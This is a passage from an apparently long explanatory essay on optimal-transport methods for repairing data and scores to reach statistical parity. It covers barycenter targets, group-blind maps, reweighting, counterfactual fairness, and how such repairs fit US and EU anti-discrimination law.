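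A designer who does not know the cutoff in advance may prefer the W₁ barycenter of the scores. If a score moves from 0.4 to 0.6, the decision changes for every cutoff between those values, which is a fifth of all cutoffs from 0 to 1. Averaged over all cutoffs, the share of changed decisions equals the average distance moved, which is what W₁ measures. The 2020 review reports a result of this kind. It also notes that nobody had found a general lower bound on how much accuracy a classifier loses under parity, because classification places so few restrictions on how labels and features are related.

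Every classifier on repaired features satisfies parity, so with ideal scores, input transport can never beat output transport at a single task. Repairing the features has other advantages:

- The designer needs no labels and no model, and one repair serves every later model.
- The guarantee covers combinations. Two scores that each satisfy parity can still reveal the group together, just as the two test scores with opposite correlations did.
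- The data can pass from one organisation to another. Xu and Strohmer describe a firm that repairs its model's output and sends it to a second firm, which combines it with other inputs. The second firm then needs everyone's protected attribute to repair its own output, so the first repair has protected nobody.

Xu and Strohmer report that, in their experiments, training on data repaired with the Gaussian formula gave almost the same accuracy as moving the scores, which they call surprising. If so, the theoretical advantage of moving the scores was small on their data.

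They also argue that optimising accuracy answers an old objection to parity. A firm can satisfy parity by choosing carelessly within the disadvantaged group, and the poor results then seem to confirm its prejudice. Under the best fair predictor, a university would instead admit the same percentage of top scorers from each racial group. Output transport has this property because it keeps the order of the ideal scores within each group. Input transport has it only when partners have similar prospects. In the example with opposite effects, a model trained on the repaired feature can do no better than random selection in either group.

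### Other common targets

Transporting every group to any common distribution gives parity, so a designer can choose the target for other reasons. The choice matters less if someone will train a new model on the repaired data. With one feature and continuous distributions, the target does not affect the repaired ranks, as Johndrow and Lum argued, so the best classifier has the same error whichever target is used. The same is true with several features when there are two groups and the target lies anywhere on the path between their distributions, including either end.

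The choice of target matters for a model that is already in use. Suppose a bank approves every applicant who scores above 50. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, but the mean is 40 for the minority, which makes up 20% of applicants, and 60 for the majority. Before repair, the bank approves 16% of the minority and 84% of the majority, or 70% of all applicants.

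| Target | Minority moves by | Majority moves by | Average squared displacement | Share approved in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₂ barycenter, population weights | 16 | 4 | 64 | 73% |
| Midpoint, equal weights | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| The majority's distribution | 20 | 0 | 80 | 84% |

The barycenter with population weights keeps the total number of approvals close to its original level, while the midpoint would cut lending by more than a quarter. Langbridge and colleagues use the midpoint because it gives both groups the same expected repair cost, and they describe it as a widely adopted target.

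Moving the minority onto the majority's distribution leaves the majority's records and decisions unchanged, but the bank then approves 84% of all applicants. A bank with a fixed budget would have to raise its cutoff and refuse some majority applicants it would otherwise have approved.

As in the SAT example, the majority's distribution is also the W₁ barycenter when the weights are the population shares. Step 4 of the flawed proof derives the average distance, then replaces it with the larger root-mean-square distance. The tightest bound the argument could have given would therefore favour the W₁ barycenter over the W₂ barycenter.

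Another possible target minimises the weighted total variation distance to the groups. With two groups of unequal size, it is again the majority's distribution, but this repair leaves as many records as possible unchanged and moves the others as far as necessary. In the bank's case, 32% of the minority keep their scores. Someone who scored 40 keeps that score with probability 0.14 and otherwise receives a higher one at random. An existing classifier can change its decision only for people whose records change, so this repair limits the number of changed decisions without any assumption about smoothness. However, the average squared displacement is larger, at least 117 compared with 80, and the repair treats identical people unequally, as random repair does.

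The target can also be fitted to a single classifier. In *Repairing without Retraining*, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019) use a descent algorithm to learn a "counterfactual distribution", a changed distribution of the disadvantaged group's inputs that reduces a given classifier's disparity. They build a pre-processor that moves the group's inputs towards this distribution, and report that it repaired several kinds of disparity on real data sets without a significant drop in accuracy. This suits a company that cannot change its model. Unlike repair to the barycenter, this repair carries no guarantee for any other classifier.

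Experiments have done little to show which target is best. Montesuma's 2026 benchmark, for example, compared ways of computing the barycenter but did not compare it with other targets.

### Changing the labels or the weights

Repairing the features does not change the labels. Xu and Strohmer describe three levels of protection for a designer to choose from.

The weakest target requires only that X̃ be independent of S. It reduces accuracy the least but gives no protection if the model also receives S.

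Xu and Strohmer's own choice also requires the ideal prediction of the repaired labels Ỹ from X̃ and S to have the same distribution in every group, as in the salary example. The better a model approximates that prediction, the closer it comes to parity, even if it uses S.

The strictest level makes X̃ and Ỹ jointly independent of S. Its fairness guarantee holds for poor models as well as good ones, and for people who use the data to predict some other column. Xu and Strohmer recommend it when nobody knows which variable a user will want to predict, and they accept that it reduces accuracy the most.

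To choose among repairs without knowing the later model, they split the error into two parts:

‖Y − h(X̃)‖ ≤ ‖Y − E(Ỹ | X̃)‖ + ‖E(Ỹ | X̃) − h(X̃)‖

Here ‖·‖ is the root-mean-square size and h is whatever model the user trains. The first part is the distance between the true labels and the best prediction that can be learned from the repaired data, and it depends only on the repair. The second part depends on how well the user trains the model, so the producer of the data minimises only the first.

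Joint repair does not solve the problem of a feature having opposite effects in the two groups. If the repair penalizes label changes heavily, it matches people with good labels in group 0 to people with good labels in group 1, whose features lean the other way, and moves both halfway between. It does the same for people with bad labels. People with good and bad labels then have the same distribution of X̃, so the feature no longer predicts the label. If the penalty is small, the repair leaves the features unchanged and averages the labels instead, and the feature again stops predicting the label.

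Reweighting leaves each person's data unchanged. FairWASP, a method that Zikai Xiong and colleagues published in 2024, weights the training records so that good labels are equally common in every group, while keeping the weighted data as close as possible to the original in Wasserstein distance. The researchers proved that whole-number weights are optimal, so the method deletes some records and duplicates others. If 60 of 100 people in one group repaid their loans and 80 of 100 in the other, the method could bring both to 70. In the first group it would drop ten people who defaulted and duplicate ten who repaid, and in the second it would do the reverse. The dropped and duplicated people would tend to have similar features, because that changes the data least.

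Every record in the reweighted data still belongs to a real person, and any ordinary training program can use the data. But the features keep their group differences, so a classifier can still predict each person's group from them. A model trained on the reweighted data may select the groups at more similar rates, because neither group repays more often than the other in that data, but this isn't guaranteed.

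## Group labels at decision time, individuals and the law

Barycenter repair uses a separate map for each group, so a lender or employer must know every new applicant's group before making a decision. Many organisations don't have this information, and some aren't allowed to ask for it. Quan Zhou and Jakub Mareček point out in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* that US rules generally bar creditors from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, except to test compliance with fair lending rules. They add that French custom discourages collecting such data, and that response rates to a voluntary questionnaire could differ between groups.

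US employers may soon have less reason to ask about sex and race. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual report in which larger companies count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The report gives totals for existing staff, so it never showed which group an applicant belonged to.

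### Wrong labels and overlapping groups

Errors in the labels undo part of the repair. For example, two equally large groups of bank applicants might have scores centred on 40 and 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. The repair adds 10 points to every score in the lower group and subtracts 10 from every score in the higher one. If the bank mislabels 10% of each group, those applicants' scores move 10 points in the wrong direction. At a cutoff of 60, the bank then approves 14% of the lower group and 23% of the higher one, a ratio of 0.63. If applicants state their own group, members of the higher group also have a reason to lie, because claiming to belong to the lower one raises their repaired score by 20 points.

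People also belong to several groups at once. Zehlike and colleagues treat each combination of attributes as a separate group and let the designer choose how much repair to apply to each, such as more for Black men if the scores are most biased against them. Zehlike and colleagues warn that if a usually disadvantaged group scores above the barycenter, a large repair takes away its advantage.

Full repair did little for the worst-off group in an experiment by Zehlike and colleagues. They simulated whole-number credit scores for 100,000 people in six groups and repaired them fully, which should give each group its proportionate share of places at any cutoff. Two of the three disadvantaged groups reached four fifths of that share once a lender accepted the top 5,000 and 27,000 people, respectively. The third, the worst-off, reached it only at 91,000, compared with 95,000 without repair. The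 researchers say their algorithm struggles with groups that are small or vary little within some range of scores. Each group had about 16,700 members, so size can't be the main cause here, but ties between whole-number scores may be.

### One map for everyone

Zhou and Mareček use a single map for everyone, so they don't need each person's group label. They need the features of the people whose data they repair and the distribution of features in each group, which could come from a census or from data that a company and a regulator collect together in a supervised trial.

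Let μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) be the shares of each group with feature value x, and μ(x) the share of the whole population. The quantity

V(x) = (μ₀(x) − μ₁(x)) / μ(x)

is positive where group 0 is over-represented and negative where group 1 is. The map is a transport plan γ from the population to a chosen target distribution, with an extra condition for every target value x̃:

Σₓ γ(x, x̃) V(x) = 0

Under this condition, each target value receives the same share of group 0 as of group 1. The algorithm starts from an approximate plan and repeatedly corrects it to match the population and the target and to satisfy the extra condition, until the plan converges.

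The condition forces the map to mix people whose features suggest different groups. One of Zhou and Mareček's examples has two possible scores and two groups of three people. One person in group 0 and two in group 1 have the low score, and the others have the high score. The only solution sends low and high scorers to each target value in the same proportions, so the new value carries no information about the original score. For the bell curves centred on 40 and 60, one solution replaces each score by its distance from 50. Both groups then have the same distribution, but a 70 and a 30 become the same value. A separate map for each group would have kept the order within the group. The loss can be much smaller with several features, because the map has to hide only the combinations that separate the groups.

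The method also assumes the people to be repaired are an unbiased sample of the population whose group distributions are known. Mortgage applicants are not a random sample of a census, so a lender would have trouble meeting this assumption. The method handles only one attribute with two groups and works on a grid of feature values. Zhou and Mareček reduced four of the five numerical Adult features to five levels each, but repairing all five would still take 10,000 grid points and a transport plan with 100 million entries.

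They tested the map on the Adult and COMPAS data with a random forest, adjusting only the features whose distributions differed between the groups by a total variation distance above 0.1. They had no separate population figures, so they calculated V from the labelled data. The experiment therefore shows how the map performs when its population figures are exactly right. The map improved the disparate impact ratio about as much as an older method that needs both group labels and true labels for training, and its results varied less. The loss of accuracy was fairly small.

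On Adult, the map worked less well for sex than for race. Education was among the forest's most useful features, but the distance between men's and women's education distributions was only 0.07, so Zhou and Mareček did not repair it at first. When they repaired education instead of weekly hours and dropped hours from the data, the ratio improved and accuracy fell.

The parity guarantee also doesn't cover their decision rule. The plan splits each person into weighted copies, and a person received a favourable prediction if their favourable copies made up at least 5% of the total weight. As with procedure B, drawing one copy at random would preserve the guarantee, but combining a person's copies does not.

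### The view of the individual

When each group has its own map, two people with the same features can receive different decisions because of their group. Suppose a bank's cutoff is 50 and the lower-scoring group makes up 20% of applicants. Before the repair, the bank approves anyone who scores 52. With population weights, the repair turns 52 into 68 for a minority applicant and into 48 for a majority applicant, who is now refused. About 12% of the majority lose approval this way, and 57% of the minority gain it.

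Zehlike and colleagues say an ideal repair would give similar people similar values, hide which group each person belongs to, never reverse the order of two people and keep the data useful. They argue that when the groups' scores follow different distributions, the first three are compatible only if everyone gets the same score. This is nearly right, but if one group scores {1, 4} and the other {2, 3}, a pass mark of 2.5 passes half of each group without using anyone's group.

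The usual reply to the refused applicant is that, with one feature, the repair preserves rank within each group, so the bank refuses the lowest scorers among the majority applicants it used to approve. This doesn't address the complaint of someone who compares themselves with a minority applicant who had the same score. Preserving rank does prevent the arbitrary choices within a group that random repair makes.

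The reply is much weaker when there are several features. In the example with two test scores whose correlations are opposite in the two groups, suppose an employer ranks applicants by three times the first score plus the second. For someone in group 1 who scored x₁ and x₂, the repaired total is (10/3)x₁ − (2/3)x₂, so a higher second score lowers the total, although the employer meant to reward it. This doesn't happen if the employer weights the tests equally, or if the map only adds a constant to each feature. An employer with a fixed scoring rule can check for such reversals in advance, or transport the final scores instead, which keeps their order within each group.

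### What the person would look like in the other group

A more ambitious defence treats the map as a counterfactual, in which a woman's repaired record reflects what her record would have been if she were a man, and the reverse for men. The choice of map matters even to people who never use transport. Kim and colleagues prove that, when both groups have densities, every model whose scores have the same distribution in both groups implies a transport map between the groups. The map pairs each person with someone in the other group who gets the same score, but parity does not require the partners to be similar.

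Kim and colleagues therefore choose the map first, then train the model to treat matched people alike. They report that the optimal map on the features gives fairer results within subsets of the population, while a map on features and labels together gives better predictions and comes closer to equality of odds.

A person's match in the other group under the transport map is their true counterfactual only if the causal model agrees with the map. With one feature, the two agree if the feature depends only on the group and an underlying trait, the trait has the same distribution in both groups, and the feature rises with the trait in both. A woman at the 70th percentile among women would then have been at the 70th percentile among men had she been a man. If the feature instead rises with the trait in one group and falls in the other, the data can look exactly the same, but the map gives the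 wrong counterfactual.

With several features, the optimal map has more ways to differ from the causal counterfactual. Suppose the first result influences the second in the example of two tests with correlation +0.8 in group 1 and −0.8 in group 0. A person in group 1 who scored 1 on both tests would still have scored 1 on the first test in group 0, but −0.6 on the second. The optimal map instead gives them ⅓ on both. If the second test influenced the first, the counterfactual scores would be −0.6 and 1. Both causal models fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires knowledge about the tests.

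*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a causal model with an unobserved trait V, such as a student's ability. The model assumes that ability is independent of gender and that an analyst can work it out from the student's record and gender. To imagine the student with the other gender, the analyst draws a new record from those of students of that gender with the same ability. The analyst redraws the record because chance events, such as a distracting neighbour during homework, could have turned out differently.

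Under this definition, predictions are counterfactually fair exactly when they satisfy parity at every level of ability. Ordinary parity is weaker. Suppose half the men and half the women are able, and a college admits all the able men and all the less able women. It satisfies ordinary parity because it admits half of each group, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their gender had been different.

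The 2026 method adjusts a model's scores rather than its inputs. It ranks each student among students of the same gender and similar ability, and gives them the barycenter's score at that rank. The remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of students used for the adjustment, so halving it takes about eight times as many students. The method also needs an unbiased estimate of ability, and people who object to tests often doubt that such an estimate is available.

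### Adjusting scores under US law

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that excludes one group more than another without enough justification. The Supreme Court established disparate impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into law in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). If an employer justifies a practice, a worker can still win by showing that a less harmful alternative would meet the employer's needs (National Women's Law Center, 2026).

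Barycenter repair reduces disparate impact by treating people differently according to their group, so it can replace the legal risk of disparate impact with that of disparate treatment. The Supreme Court addressed this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the source of the firefighter data that Feldman and colleagues repaired. New Haven had discarded the results of promotion exams because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer may do this only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

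For hiring and promotion tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 goes further, adding a section to Title VII that forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to the US Employment Service's practice in the 1980s of converting aptitude scores to percentiles within racial and ethnic groups. This is the same conversion as F_s(x), the first half of the one-feature barycenter formula.

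An employer who used a separate map for each group to adjust applicants' test scores would violate the section, even if the repair were small. The law is less clear for other features, such as years of work. Repairing only the training data would leave applicants' scores unchanged, but new applicants' features would keep their group differences, and the parity guarantee would no longer hold. A group-blind map does not adjust people according to their own group, although a court could still examine the employer's reasons for adopting it.

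Federal policy has also weakened the legal incentive to repair data. President Trump's April 2025 executive order aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (McGuireWoods, 2025). The Justice Department then removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. In a June 2026 opinion, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) argued that unequal effects should create liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It described the EEOC's older approach as "a qualified racial-proportionality mandate". The Justice Department says employers need only show that a practice is reasonable or useful, or that it serves a valid business purpose.

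Later that month, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. By October, the proposal to rescind the EEOC's guidelines on selection procedures had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

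However, these changes leave the statute in place. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). As of December 2026, people can still sue employers over unequal effects, and the 1991 ban on adjusting scores still applies.

### Transport and European law

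Zehlike and colleagues argue that transport can fit legal standards in both the EU and the US. Unjustified unequal effects count as indirect discrimination under EU law, and Zehlike and colleagues put the usual warning level at a ratio of 75% there and 80% in the US. A larger gap is harder to justify, so a company can use partial repair to reduce its risk while keeping as much accuracy as possible.

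They also distinguish designing a selection procedure from changing its results after candidates have scores, when courts allow less correction. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected an automatic and unconditional preference based on a protected attribute. Zehlike and colleagues conclude that a human reviewer must be able to overrule the repaired ranking. They maintain that their method imposes no quota, because a group still benefits in a year when its candidates are stronger. This is true of partial repair, but total repair selects the same share of every group at any cutoff, however strong the candidates are.

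Some of the paper's legal support is out of date. The paper cites a 2016 Supreme Court decision that allowed a university to consider race as part of a review of each applicant. In 2023 the Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so using race to repair college applicants' scores would now be very hard to defend.

In 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that insurers may not use gender to set prices, and Zehlike and colleagues suggest total repair of drivers' risk scores as a way to comply. But a man and a woman with identical records would then have different scores, and could pay different premiums, because of their gender. Removing the average difference between men and women in this way arguably brings back the individual difference that the ruling prohibits.

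Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act (2024) allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process especially sensitive data, including group labels such as ethnic origin, religion or health, only when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are outside this category, so the ordinary rules on personal data apply to them.

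Article 10(5) of the Act allows such collection outside regulatory sandboxes, and for correcting bias as well as detecting it. Zhou and Mareček describe the Act more narrowly, as allowing collection in sandboxes for auditing but not for training. The article suits a group-blind map, which needs group data only to estimate the two distributions. Barycenter repair needs each applicant's group at every decision, and the bank or employer making that decision is often not the system's provider, to whom the permission applies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a wider permission that would also cover organisations using AI systems, so a company relying on the article would need to check the current text.

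### Is parity the right goal?

Statistical parity conflicts with a perfect predictor, and Kim and colleagues recount two other objections to it that Cynthia Dwork and others raised in 2012. First, a company can meet parity by targeting the wrong subset of a group, for example, among women, showing a job advert only to those least likely to apply. Second, careless selection can set off a self-fulfilling prophecy.

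Xu and Strohmer reply that the most accurate predictor under parity selects the top scorers in each group. This reply is sound if the scores rank people about equally well in both groups. When the scores are less informative about the disadvantaged group, its selected members will do worse on average even though the company chose them in good faith, so the self-fulfilling prophecy can still occur. The reply also doesn't answer the objection that a real difference in the true labels should lead to different selection rates.

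Total repair of the features limits targeting in another way. It makes the repaired features independent of the group, so parity also holds within any subset defined by them. Parity can still fail within subsets defined by the original features. In Hacker and Wiedemann's college example, the college admits applicants with raw scores near 0.5 from group A and rejects those from group B.

The strongest argument for parity is that the recorded data misrepresent people. Zehlike and colleagues describe two opposite assumptions, "we're all equal" and "what you see is what you get", and treat the amount of repair as a choice of where to stand between them. They suggest more repair where a decision shapes someone's future, as in college admissions or access to housing, and less where it rewards past performance, which they think may include job applications. But a job also shapes a person's future,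 so their distinction gives little guidance on hiring, where the law is strictest.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law on different grounds. Burrows says any screening tool should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. An employer could respond by dropping a feature that doesn't predict performance, without using a group-specific map or committing to equal selection rates.

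A lender can partly test whether its data misrepresent people. If borrowers from the disadvantaged group repay more often than others with the same score, the score understates how likely they are to repay, and the size of the gap suggests how much to raise it. If repayment rates at each score are equal, the argument for parity needs a reason the comparison can't detect, such as unequal access to education or biased repayment records. The test covers only people who received loans, so the lender learns little from it about applicants it has always refused.
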